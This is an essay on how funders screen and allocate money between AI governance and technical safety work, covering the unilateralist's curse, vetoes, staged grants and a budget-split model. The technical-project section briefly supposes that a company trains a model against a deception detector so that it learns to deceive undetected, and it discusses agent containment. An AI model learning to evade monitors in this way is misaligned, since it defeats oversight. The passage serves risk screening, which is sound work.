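*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when several well-meaning people can each start a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it goes ahead, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. One of its historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done and hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

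Suppose five funders consider the same proposal, which goes ahead if any of them pays for it. Each estimates the project's true value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. If the true value is −1, a funder approves only when its error is above +1, so each has an 84% chance of correctly rejecting the project. The chance that all five reject it is 0.84⁵, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that somebody funds it, even though none of them is careless or selfish.

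Vetoes produce the opposite mistake, which is rejecting good projects. Suppose a project's true value is +1 and any of five advisers can block it. If each adviser independently approves with a probability of 0.84, all five approve with a probability of 0.42. A fund that gives every adviser a veto to guard against a lone enthusiast will therefore reject more than half of the projects of this quality.

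The table compares these rules with three others. "Bad" means a true value of −1 and "good" means +1. In the last two columns, half of the variance in each person's error comes from a source all five share, such as the same mistaken briefing.

| Rule for five people | Funds a bad project (separate errors) | Funds a good project (separate errors) | Funds a bad project (half-shared errors) | Funds a good project (half-shared errors) |
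|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can fund it | 58% | over 99% | 41% | 99% |
| Any one can fund it, but only if the estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% | 8% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 11% | 89% |
| Average estimate above zero | 1% | 99% | 10% | 90% |
| All must approve | under 1% | 42% | 1% | 59% |

Majority votes and averages work best when people make independent errors, because those errors tend to cancel out. If all five people made exactly the same error, voting or averaging would be no better than asking one of them, and they would fund the bad project 16% of the time. As errors overlap more, lone enthusiasts and lone vetoes become less of a problem, but only because the group has fewer independent opinions.

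Funders probably make many of the same mistakes. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told CAIP that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. If four other evaluators consulted the same people, the five votes would reflect roughly one opinion. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a milder case. At this fund, which specialises in AI risk, one grantmaker writes an assessment and scores the proposal from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores, and the average has to pass a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The managers' mistakes would be more independent if they scored the proposal before reading their colleague's assessment.

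Averaging can also hide a warning. If four managers give +5 and the fifth gives −5, the average is 3, which would pass most of the thresholds in that range. That is the right result if the fifth manager is pessimistic in general, but a bad one if the fifth is the only virologist. A fund could require the other managers to discuss any strongly negative score before including it in the average.

The second row of the table is useful for funders who can't talk to one another. Each funds a project only if its estimate of the project's value exceeds a threshold above zero, because it may be the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, where projects are worth zero on average, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Guessing how many others could fund the same project is hard, but even a rough guess is better than ignoring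 them.

A funder considering a proposal that others have rejected should ask them why, if possible. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and a funder likes a proposal that four others have rejected. If all five judged its merits separately, the chance that it is good is under 1%. If the other four had run out of money, their rejections are not evidence about its quality. CAIP's rejections in 2025 were partly due to a lack of money, since funders told it that they had more good policy groups than they could afford.

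Some critics doubt that lone enthusiasts do much harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The reply is that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a little more of it did good.

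Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. He argues that the curse matters most where no such check exists, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. This suggests that AI funders should be more tolerant of a lone enthusiast who wants to draft an ordinary bill, which many other people will examine, than of one who wants to publish a training method, which nobody can take back.

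### The cost of saying no

Sam Hilton, the applicant who started the 2022 dispute, had heard that the LTFF sometimes sent policy grant applications to a range of outside experts, any of whom could block them. He feared that if the experts objected to different things, together they would reject almost everything. An LTFF manager replied in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund generally paid for a project if one manager was excited about it, and made it difficult for colleagues to veto. Habryka added that the fund rarely asked more than one or two outside experts, though perhaps more for policy than for other work, and that a negative answer usually meant no grant. In the model above, a good project gets past two such experts 71% of the time, which is much better than 42% but still means that almost three in ten good projects are rejected.

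Hilton also thought funders ignored ways that money can make a project safer. Suppose a policy project has an expected benefit of 2 units and a 10% chance of causing 30 units of harm, so its expected value is 2 − 3 = −1. With extra money, the applicant could hire an experienced communications adviser and cut the chance of harm to 4%. This would raise the expected value to 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, before subtracting the adviser's cost. A funder who only asks whether the proposal is too risky as written will reject it without discovering this option.

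Refusing a grant does further harm if the applicant goes ahead anyway. The unfunded version of the project is worth −1 and the funded version 0.8, so the grant would have been worth 1.8 units. Applicants therefore have a reason to say that nothing will stop them, and a funder who always believes this will end up paying people to be less reckless. It makes sense for funders to ask what applicants have already done without the money.

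Some opportunities also expire. Hilton's example was COVID, when governments were briefly eager for advice on pandemics. He also feared that a much higher bar for action than for research would make effective altruism a community that discourages everyone except thinkers.

Bergal's defence, that the projects she rejected had little upside, is fairly convincing for AI. Hilton himself thought that AI policy in Britain had a minimal chance of reducing existential risk at the time. He was more hopeful about policy on pandemics and general risk, and reported that a parliamentary group he had worked with achieved a policy change about every nine months, for £35,000 each. That is cheap, but it doesn't show how much the changes reduced risk.

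He had less success with his request for openness. Bergal had sometimes rejected a project because of something she was told in confidence about the people running it, and she wouldn't name her sources. An applicant can't correct a false rumour without hearing it, but people may stop giving warnings if they expect to be named. Anonymity is still common. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, three of that year's twelve evaluators chose not to be identified. A reasonable compromise is to tell the applicant what the concern is but not who raised it.

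### Judgement without a scorecard

The former CAIP employee quoted in earlier sections, who handled its applications to funders, objected that their decisions were too informal. Open Philanthropy's rejection contained no scores. Open Philanthropy discussed CAIP's political aptitude and lobbying record, but didn't explain how it had measured them or how they compared with the merits of a research group. He found no discussion of three of Open Philanthropy's six published criteria, including whether an applicant understands the risks of its own project. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, sent an even vaguer letter, and the LTFF sent a form letter.

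He had once run public grant rounds for homelessness services, where applicants could see in advance that enrolling clients in health insurance was worth up to three points. He wanted AI funders to publish a similar scoring guide. Funders who disagreed with a proposal's total score could overrule it if they wrote down why.

The funders' replies were mixed. One LTFF manager said that no functioning fund in the world had formal criteria, but the former employee disproved this with scoring guides from several foundations. Another had once liked estimating, in millionths, how much each grant would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, but now thought this was too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best judgement. A third feared that applicants would game the targets. For example, if meetings with Congress earn points, a group can hold hundreds of them with aides who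 have no influence. The former employee would also score the quality of the meetings, but that score would still depend on someone's judgement.

He is right that written scores make it harder to favour friends or familiar kinds of work without noticing, but funders can't use the scores to check whether the weights are correct. A homelessness programme can count how many of its clients are housed after a year, while AI funders may never find out whether a grant reduced the chance of catastrophe. He accepts that they get very little feedback of this kind.

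A total score can also hide a serious risk. Suppose a proposal for testing AI agents gets five out of five for its team, its plan, its budget and its importance, and zero for keeping the agents contained. It scores 20 out of 25 and could easily beat a safe project. A funder should require every proposal to control its worst risks, whatever its other scores.

Funders can learn less about this from ordinary foundations than he suggests. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a 2015 survey of 200 donors, in which 76% said they didn't ask applicants about risks to the project. The article focuses mostly on projects that fail to achieve their aim. It sensibly recommends asking what might derail the work, but an AI funder also needs to ask who would be worse off if the work succeeded.

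### Questions for a governance project

If a group asks for $300,000 to persuade Congress to make AI companies report serious incidents, the funder should first find out exactly what the group will ask Congress to do. It could request the page that the group would leave with a congressional aide, stating which companies must report, what counts as serious, who receives the reports and what happens to a company that doesn't report. If the group can't write this page, it isn't ready to lobby Congress.

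The funder can then ask what would happen if the law described on the page changed. Would the group still support the bill if Congress removed the penalties? Would companies stop looking for incidents if their reports became public? An applicant that has thought about this will have answers, and will be able to describe a version of the law it would oppose. Hilton pointed out that one database alone contains more than 250 policy proposals on existential risk, so the funder needs to know that this one is good and that the office it targets can act on it.

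A group's standing with both parties is easier to check than most parts of a proposal. The group can list the Republican and Democratic offices that have agreed to meet it, and say what its leaders and main donors have done in recent elections. With the group's permission, the funder can call one aide from each party and ask whether they would want a second meeting. If every office on the list belongs to one party, the funder might still pay for the research and drafting, but ask the group to find an ally in the other party before it campaigns.

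Other advocates will know things that the applicant doesn't. They may be about to propose a similar bill, or may have seen the applicant antagonize a committee chair. The funder should ask them for facts rather than permission, because asking permission would give each group a veto, and an established group may not want a competitor. If two groups say that the applicant's plan conflicts with a bill they are negotiating, it is worth calling both groups and the applicant.

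An exit plan addresses Bergal's concern about organisations that outlive their usefulness. Some applicants told Hilton that a funder had worried they would be successful and hard to shut down. The incident-reporting group could start as a two-year project inside an existing charity, with an agreed date for deciding whether to continue and a named person who would take over its contacts in Congress. The proposed law also needs an exit, perhaps a review after three years or a sunset clause.

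A project that only studies incident reporting needs fewer of these checks. The funder should still ask who will read the study, since a recommendation written for a Senate committee is closer to lobbying than one written for a journal.

### Questions for a technical project

Suppose a team wants $300,000 to train a small model that reads the transcripts of larger models and flags signs of deception. The team plans to release this detector to everyone. A company might use it to sell more trustworthy products. It might also train its own model against the detector, which could teach that model to deceive in ways the detector misses.

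The funder can ask the team for a rough estimate of the spillover: how much sooner AGI might arrive if every developer adopted the detector, how likely that is, and how much of the effect would have happened anyway. If the answers are two days, 10%, and three-quarters, the expected effect is 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05 days, or a little over an hour. That result is too rough to rely on, but it lets a reviewer challenge a specific assumption, such as whether the first number should be two months.

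The ARM Fund tries to screen out work that could speed up AI considerably or that makes a dangerous system look safe. A publication plan helps with both. The team should say, before it has any results, who will review them for danger and what it would hold back. It should also promise to publish disappointing findings. If a deception detector catches 90% of the deceptions planted by its own designers but only 40% of those planted by another team, a company could quote the first number and leave out the second. The funder can require, as a condition of the grant, that the two numbers appear together.

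Containment matters most when the project runs AI agents that can act on other computers. The team should be able to say which machines can reach the internet, who watches the agents while they run, and who can stop them at any hour. Before the first run, someone from outside the team should try to reach the internet from the test machines. In 2026, Anthropic was wrong about whether its agents had internet access, and a test like this is an easy way to catch that mistake. The funder should also check that every task can be solved without breaking the rules.

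The transcript detector needs almost none of these precautions, because it only reads text. Asking its designers for a full security plan would waste their time and might teach them to fill in the form without thinking about it. It is better to ask every applicant two or three short questions about harm, and to investigate further only when an answer is worrying.

### Paying in stages

A funder who can't tell whether a project is good can pay for a small part of it first. Suppose half the projects of some type are worth +10 and the other half −12. Funding one in full has an expected value of −1, so the funder should refuse. Now suppose a pilot produces a tenth of the full project's effect, good or bad, and afterwards the funder can tell whether the project is good or bad with 80% accuracy.

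A good project yields 1 from the pilot and, four times in five, another 9, for an average gain of 8.2. A bad one loses 1.2 in the pilot and, one time in five, another 10.8, for an average loss of 3.36. The expected value of the staged grant is half of 8.2 minus half of 3.36, or about +2.4.

This depends on the pilot being informative and fairly harmless. If the funder's judgement afterwards is no better than chance, the expected value drops to about −0.6. If a bad project does all of its harm during the pilot, the value is −1.9, which is worse than funding everything at once. Examples include a small grant to publish a dangerous method or to hold a first meeting that offends a key senator.

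The break between stages should therefore come just before the irreversible step. The incident-reporting group might get $60,000 to write its page, consult other advocates and find a sponsor in each party, and the remaining $240,000 only after that. The detector team might get most of its money for the research and the rest after an outside reviewer has read the results. A group that tests agents could get the money for its live runs after someone has checked the network.

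Grant conditions are safer when they depend on what the grantee does, such as completing a security check or publishing all results, than when they depend on outcomes. An advocacy group paid when its bill passes has a reason to accept a bad bill, and a safety team paid when its method works has a reason to conclude that it does.

Somebody also has to check whether the grantee has met the conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally doesn't track grantees after a grant, and leaves any reporting to whoever sends the money. Its matching pledges are conditional in a different way, since Tallinn gives only if other donors do too. At a rate of two to one, a $100,000 gift brings in another $200,000. Matching adds a second opinion if the other donors have examined the project, but not if they gave mainly because of the match.

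Habryka's platform lets chosen people make immediate grants from their own budgets. If a project that received $10,000 this way does well in the next full round, the first $10,000 of its award goes back to the grantor. Grantors can therefore act quickly, but they run short of money if nobody else shares their enthusiasm. A weaker incentive pushes the other way, because evaluators on *Lightcone Commons* receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations and nothing for advising donors to keep their money.

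Close supervision is expensive, so funders should match it to a project's risk. In one scheme described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the safest projects need only a half-hour phone call every quarter, while the riskiest may have to send monthly accounts and receive a quarterly visit. An AI funder could use the same scale and give the closest supervision to projects such as a campaign just before an election or a test with agents on the open internet.

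Staged funding is hard on the people who depend on the money. A researcher with three months of funding may take a safer job in the second month, and good founders may never start. The Transformative AI Fund cites months of uncertain fundraising as a reason people don't found organisations. A funder can reduce this problem by setting aside the whole $300,000 at the start and promising to release the rest if the group meets the agreed conditions, so the group doesn't have to justify its existence again.

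## How to divide a budget between the two

A funder can use screening to decide which proposals are good enough to pay for, but not how to divide a budget between governance and technical work.

### How funders divide their money now

None of the large funders seems to publish separate totals for governance and technical work. The closest figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. As recently as spring 2026, it expected to spend about $1 billion on AI safety and biological risks combined.

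The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a guess of $400 million for all of Coefficient's AI grants in 2025. Subtracting the $351 million leaves roughly $50 million, or an eighth, for governance. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different methods and some people trained with fieldbuilding money go into policy.

The bulletin also has estimates for other funders. The five largest are:

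| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |

Together, the five would go from about $525 million to $1.73 billion in a year, though several of the 2026 figures are guesses. Longview's, for example, comes from doubling what it moved in the first half of the year.

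Coefficient's biggest recent grants suggest most of the new money is going to technical work. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Another $68 million over three years is for Epoch AI, which could count as either technical or governance work. In Coefficient's public records, the largest grant one donor could find to a lobbying group was $3 million, in 2024. But Coefficient has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and GovAI plans to expand there too.

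Governance looked less neglected a few years ago. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which adds up individual grants, reports $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023, so governance received about 43% of the combined total. These data leave out a lot, though. They show only about $1 million for interpretability across all years, which looks far too low, and they count fieldbuilding separately.

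Classifying a single grant differently can also change the totals. The same source counts $43.2 million of technical spending by Open Philanthropy in 2017, including the $30 million for OpenAI. If between 35% and 90% of that grant was for governance, as Luke Muehlhauser guessed, the technical total falls to between $16 million and $33 million.

### Checking the advocates' figures

People who want more money for advocacy often say that governance has three researchers for every advocate. The figure comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP. In 2025 he went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

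The ratio depends on whom he counted. He left out CAIP's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, and including them as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also left out 22 people at Epoch AI and 64 at three British groups whose research is useful to Americans. Adding those to his original count raises the ratio to 5.2. So "three to one" is a reasonable summary of his data. But he hasn't published the list, so nobody else can check how he classified people.

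Green-Lowe argues that advocates should outnumber researchers, because governance research mostly does good by making advocates more effective, and a few advocates can use only so much research. This is a good argument about research written for lobbyists, but it is weaker for a study that advocates in ten countries can use, or for an institute that trains future officials. In 2025, for example, people left GovAI's programmes for the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute, among other places.

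The other common figure is that advocacy gets less than 3% of AI safety funding. The former CAIP employee's best guess was 2.5% of about $800 million a year, or $20 million. But his 90% confidence range was 1% to 15%, so the share could be well above 3%. He also counted only direct lobbying and similar work, so including public campaigns by ordinary charities would raise the share.

Some counts of policy grants are too low because they rely on keyword searches. One donor searched for the word "policy" among 158 grants that Coefficient made in 2025 and found three. A commenter quickly named five more, each above $1 million, including one to GovAI.

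The 3% figure was plausible for 2025 but is out of date if it includes elections. Public First's $63 million for the 2026 elections is by itself about 3.6% of what the five funders in the table expected to give in 2026. Lobbying between elections may still be short of money.

### What American tax law allows

Part of the gap between research and lobbying comes from tax law. Donors to American 501(c)(3) charities can deduct their gifts, but these charities may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates. Many can choose a lobbying limit based on their spending, which is 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $3 million can therefore spend up to $300,000 of it on lobbying.

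Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter rules. A foundation pays a penalty tax if it lobbies for AI laws or earmarks a grant for lobbying. It can still give general support to a charity that lobbies within the charity's legal limit, and pay for nonpartisan research that lobbyists later use.

A 501(c)(4) group, whose donors get no tax deduction, has no such limits and can also do some election work. Many foundations, company matching schemes and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants) can't or won't support such groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported several, but it is small. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that 86% of the fund's $34 million went to AI, or about $29 million across all kinds of AI projects.

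For an individual, the lost deduction works like a price difference. Take a donor with an income of $5 million who wants to give $1 million to a research charity in 2026. The first 0.5% of income, $25,000, earns no deduction, and the remaining $975,000 saves 35% in federal tax, or $341,250. The gift really costs $658,750. For the same personal cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a lobbying group, so lobbying has to do about 52% more good per dollar to be the better choice. (State taxes and gifts of shares would change the figure.)

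Donors should therefore specialise to some extent, and two with the same beliefs could have completely different budgets. For example, a foundation that can't earmark money for lobbying could fund research, while individuals who have already used up their tax advantages fund lobbying groups.

### A simple model of the split

A simple model can show how much the risk of harm should matter. Suppose that spending x units of money on one class of projects produces a value of a√x − hx, where a measures how much good the class does and h is the expected harm per unit of money. The square root means that each extra unit does less good than the last. With a = 10, the first unit produces 10 units of benefit, while the fifth adds only about 2.4.

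Let t be the money for technical work and g the money for governance. A funder has 10 units to spend, a is 10 for both classes, and h is 0.5 for technical work and 1 for governance. The total value is

V = 10√t − 0.5t + 10√g − g, with t + g = 10

At the best split, the funder can't gain by moving a little money from one class to the other, so the last bit of money must add the same value in both. The slope of 10√x is 5/√x, which gives

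5/√t − 0.5 = 5/√g − 1

Replacing g with 10 − t and rearranging gives

1/√(10 − t) − 1/√t = 0.1

The left side is zero at t = 5 and rises as t increases. It reaches 0.1 when t is about 6.1, so technical work gets about 6.1 units and governance 3.9. If the harm rates are swapped, governance gets about 6.1 units and technical work 3.9.

In this example, governance work does twice as much expected harm per unit as technical work, but the best split still gives it 39% of the money. That split produces a value of 37.5. An even split produces 37.2, which is less than 1% lower, so small errors in the split hardly matter. Funding no governance at all produces only 26.6, a loss of 29%.

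This conclusion follows partly from the model's use of a square-root curve. The curve is infinitely steep at zero, so in the model the first small grant is always worth making, however harmful that class of projects is. Real funders rarely start from zero, because others have already paid for the most obvious projects.

### Other people's money

Suppose other funders have already put 40 units into technical work and 3 into governance. The first new unit for technical work is worth about 0.29 (5/√40 − 0.5), while even the tenth new unit for governance is worth about 0.39 (5/√13 − 1). The funder should now give all 10 units to governance, although governance still has twice the harm rate.

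Several funders who notice the same gap can overfund it if they don't coordinate. Suppose two funders of this size each reason this way without telling the other. Each one's choice would be right if the other had not acted, but together they give governance 20 new units. The best joint plan would give it about 13.5 and put the remaining 6.5 into technical work.

Funders can also displace each other's grants. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the technical research group FAR.AI had Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters in 2025. If a small donor gave such a group $1 million and Coefficient gave it $1 million less in response, the donor would in effect have paid for whatever Coefficient funded next.

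It can be hard to tell why a good group is short of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser wrote that his team had too few people to spend the money available. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that a group might have a funding gap because it wants other funders, because the extra work falls below Coefficient's bar, or because nobody has had time to look at its request. Another donor's money is most useful in the last case, and may be fairly useful in the first. A commenter sensibly suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to each group.

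A shortage of grantmakers may also affect the split. If a $70 million renewal for a technical group takes 200 hours to investigate, and a $500,000 grant to a new lobbying group takes 60, a grantmaker gives out 42 times as much money per hour of work on the renewal. A busy team could end up funding mostly large technical groups without deciding that technical work is better. Muehlhauser's team is trying to create new organisations, which takes more staff time per dollar, so it isn't simply choosing the fastest grants.

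### Grants that affect one another

The model treats each class as separate and each unit of harm as independent. Neither is true.

One failed campaign can reduce the value of other policy grants. Imagine ten policy grants worth 1 unit each, one of which pays for an election campaign with a 20% chance of causing a scandal. If the scandal would halve the value of the other nine, the expected loss is 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9 units, which cancels nearly all of the campaign's 1 unit of benefit. A donor with no other policy grants should count this loss too, because it is the same size whoever paid for the other nine.

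Funders should review related technical grants together, because the grants can interact in ways that are hard to see one at a time. Suppose five teams each build one part of a tool that would automate AI research and bring AGI forward by ten weeks, but the tool works only when all five parts exist. A funder who reviews the teams separately will find that each of the first four causes no acceleration by itself, and may notice the danger only when the fifth applies. If all five teams are instead developing the same method, adding up their separate effects will overstate the harm by counting the same acceleration more than once.

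Governance and technical work can also depend on each other. For example, a research team might have a 50% chance of finding a method that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if every developer used it. Without a law, only some developers would adopt it, and the risk would fall by 1 point. A campaign might have a 20% chance of winning a law that makes the best available method mandatory.

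The research alone is worth 0.5 points in expectation, and the campaign alone is worth nothing, since there is no method to require. Together they are worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.8 points. A funder who scored the two separately would miss that the campaign adds 0.3 points if somebody funds the research, and that the research is worth 60% more if somebody funds the campaign.

Governance and technical projects can also offset each other. A law that limits the largest training runs could cancel some of the acceleration that safety research causes. Research that makes AI more profitable could give companies more money to fight such a law.

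### If time is short

Short timelines make slow projects less valuable. If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, a ten-year research programme has a 74% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and a two-year campaign has a 94% chance. If the yearly chance is 10%, these chances fall to 35% and 81%. The research programme loses more than half of its value, while the campaign loses about a seventh.

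This favours quick projects more than governance. A team can test a safeguard on today's models in a few months, while the EU's high-risk rules won't begin to apply until more than three years after its AI Act became law. Coefficient has responded to shorter timelines by giving more to technical groups, and has set up a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, thinks most of its work is worth doing even if AI takes longer.

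Waiting to spend also has a drawback, even if the money is kept safe. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same amount in two years. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that he expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. If he is right, money will soon be easier to find than capable organisations, which is a reason to start those organisations now. But new donors whose wealth comes from AI companies may be reluctant to fund campaigns against those companies, so other funders might want to reserve money for those campaigns.

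### When to cap the worst outcome

Some funders would rather set a limit on harm than weigh it against benefits. The strictest version is to choose the budget whose worst outcome is least bad. This gives no guidance, because a catastrophe could happen under any budget, even if the funder spends nothing. A useful limit has to apply to how much a grant adds to the risk, or to how much money goes to a dangerous kind of work.

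In the model, a moderate cap on governance of 2 units out of 10 lowers the value only slightly, from 37.5 to 36.4 (about 3%). If the funder has badly underestimated the harm from governance, and the true rate is 5 instead of 1, the original split is worth 21.8 and the capped one 28.4. The cap therefore raises expected value if the chance of such an error is above about 14%.

A funder who maximises expected value doesn't need the cap if they do the calculation. If they believed in that 14% chance, they would raise the estimated harm rate to about 1.56 and cut governance to 2.9 units anyway, which works better than the cap. The cap is useful for funders who suspect they will forget to do this, or will talk themselves into a low estimate because they like the project.

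Caps are easier to defend when a harm would spread to the rest of the funder's grants, as when a national scandal damages all of its policy work. They also make sense when the harm would fall on outsiders who haven't agreed to it, as with tests in which AI agents could reach other people's computers. A cap is a poor choice for ordinary governance research, where the likely harm is small and the cap mostly blocks useful work.

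A cap on all governance spending would restrict research along with election campaigns. Separate caps on election spending and on new training methods would leave the rest of the budget unrestricted.

### The case for advocacy

In a 2025 report commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argues that the next dollar should go to advocacy instead of technical or policy research. He recommends paying people to talk to policymakers about extinction risk and to draft legislation. His main reason is that advocacy is neglected. Companies and philanthropists already pay for a lot of technical research, and several grantmakers look for gaps in it, while companies' political spending mostly opposes safety rules.

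He also thinks that researchers would ideally spend 10 to 20 years working out good AI policies before anyone campaigned for them, but that AGI may arrive first. He considers both research and politics unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, but is more hopeful about politics. He thinks researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, while the public supports regulation and California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. The state laws passed since then partly support his view, although California's is much weaker than SB 1047.

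He replies that advocates have to risk backfiring at some point, because laws don't pass without advocacy. Waiting makes sense only if a later campaign would be less likely to backfire, and he found few people who argued that. He also isn't very worried about imperfect laws, because in a brief review of historical cases he found that weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not.

Dickens's evidence on backfiring is weaker. An earlier review persuaded him that peaceful protests increase public support, and he infers that milder advocacy is probably safe too. But the protests in the best studies were nationwide and influenced voters. Asya Bergal was concerned about a policymaker meeting one unimpressive advocate, and studies of protests provide little evidence about that. Dickens admits that he has no policy background and that some people he respects think advocacy backfires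 by default. He also accepts that past warnings about AI encouraged people to build it, and he wants advocates to stress the danger instead of AI's importance.

Neglect isn't enough to establish Dickens's conclusion either, because politics also has to be tractable. In the example where other funders had already given 40 units to technical work and 3 to governance, all 10 new units should go to governance. But if governance money does only half as much good at every level of spending (a = 5 instead of 10), governance should get just 1.2 of them.

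### The case for political donations

Some donors go further and prefer political groups or candidates to research charities. They argue that companies can ignore a costly safety technique unless a law requires it. By one donor's count, the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000.

That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because it sets a whole industry against one group and much industry lobbying on AI has nothing to do with safety. But even if the ratio is ten times too high, the industry still spends more than 30 times as much.

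Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, estimates that the best donations to candidates and political action committees do about five times as much good as donations to the best 501(c)(4) lobbying groups. If he is right, these political donations beat a tax-deductible research grant as long as a dollar to the lobbying groups does at least 30% as much good as a dollar of research. Individual donors also have an advantage over large foundations, because the law limits how much each person can give directly to a candidate, and a large foundation can't give anything.

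Nobody seems to have checked the estimate independently, and Public First's costly defeat in the Manhattan primary shows that election money can achieve very little. A small gift to an overlooked candidate who would champion a bill could be far better value. But it would still be partisan, so this case depends on election money being very effective, not merely underfunded.

### The case for keeping technical research dominant

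The best argument for technical research is that somebody has to solve the technical problem eventually, unless people never build AGI. A law can't require a safety method that doesn't exist. A pause gives researchers time, but they need money and staff to use it. Once they find a reliable method, developers in every country can adopt it, whichever party is in power.

Technical groups can also use more money than governance groups. Experiments on large models need expensive computing power, while a lobbying campaign depends on a few trusted people and may gain little from a fourth or fifth lobbyist. Too much political spending can even provoke a larger response from opponents.

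Shares of spending exaggerate how far technical work dominates, because technical researchers cost more than advocates. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, and an advocate costs $250,000, a $100 million budget with 90% for technical work pays for 90 researchers and 40 advocates, so about 70% of the people funded do technical work.

However, companies and governments already pay for technical research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute alone, and finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Governments don't usually pay people to lobby them, so philanthropists have less help funding that work. Technical research may also dominate today more because of the field's history than because of any calculation. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe donors and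 activists whose founding institutions treated alignment as a technical problem from the start. They contrast this with climate change and animal welfare, which activists presented early on as social problems.

### Which assumptions change the answer

The table applies the model to a budget of 10 units under different assumptions. Unless a row gives other values, a is 10 for both classes, and h is 0.5 for technical work and 1 for governance.

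| Assumption changed | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Harm rates swapped | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Governance benefit (a) is 15 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Technical benefit (a) is 15 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Governance benefit is 20 and its harm rate is 3 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Others have given 40 to technical work and 3 to governance | 0 | 10 |
| Others have given 40 and 3, and governance benefit is 5 | 8.8 | 1.2 |

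Dickens's view resembles the row with a governance benefit of 15, combined with the heavy technical spending by others. Defenders of technical research would choose the row with a technical benefit of 15, or say that governance is neglected because it deserves to be, as in the last row. The row with a benefit of 20 and a harm rate of 3 is closest to the case for political donations. Election money gets less than half of the budget in that row, even though it does twice as much good as research, because its harm rate is six times as high.

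Doubling one harm rate moves about 1 unit in the first row. Changing the estimate of what others have already funded, or of how much good the next governance grant does, can move almost the whole budget. So when funders disagree about the split, risk may be the wrong thing to argue about. Nobody can look up how much good a grant will do, but funders could each publish what they give to governance research, policy engagement and technical work, so that others don't have to guess what has already been funded.
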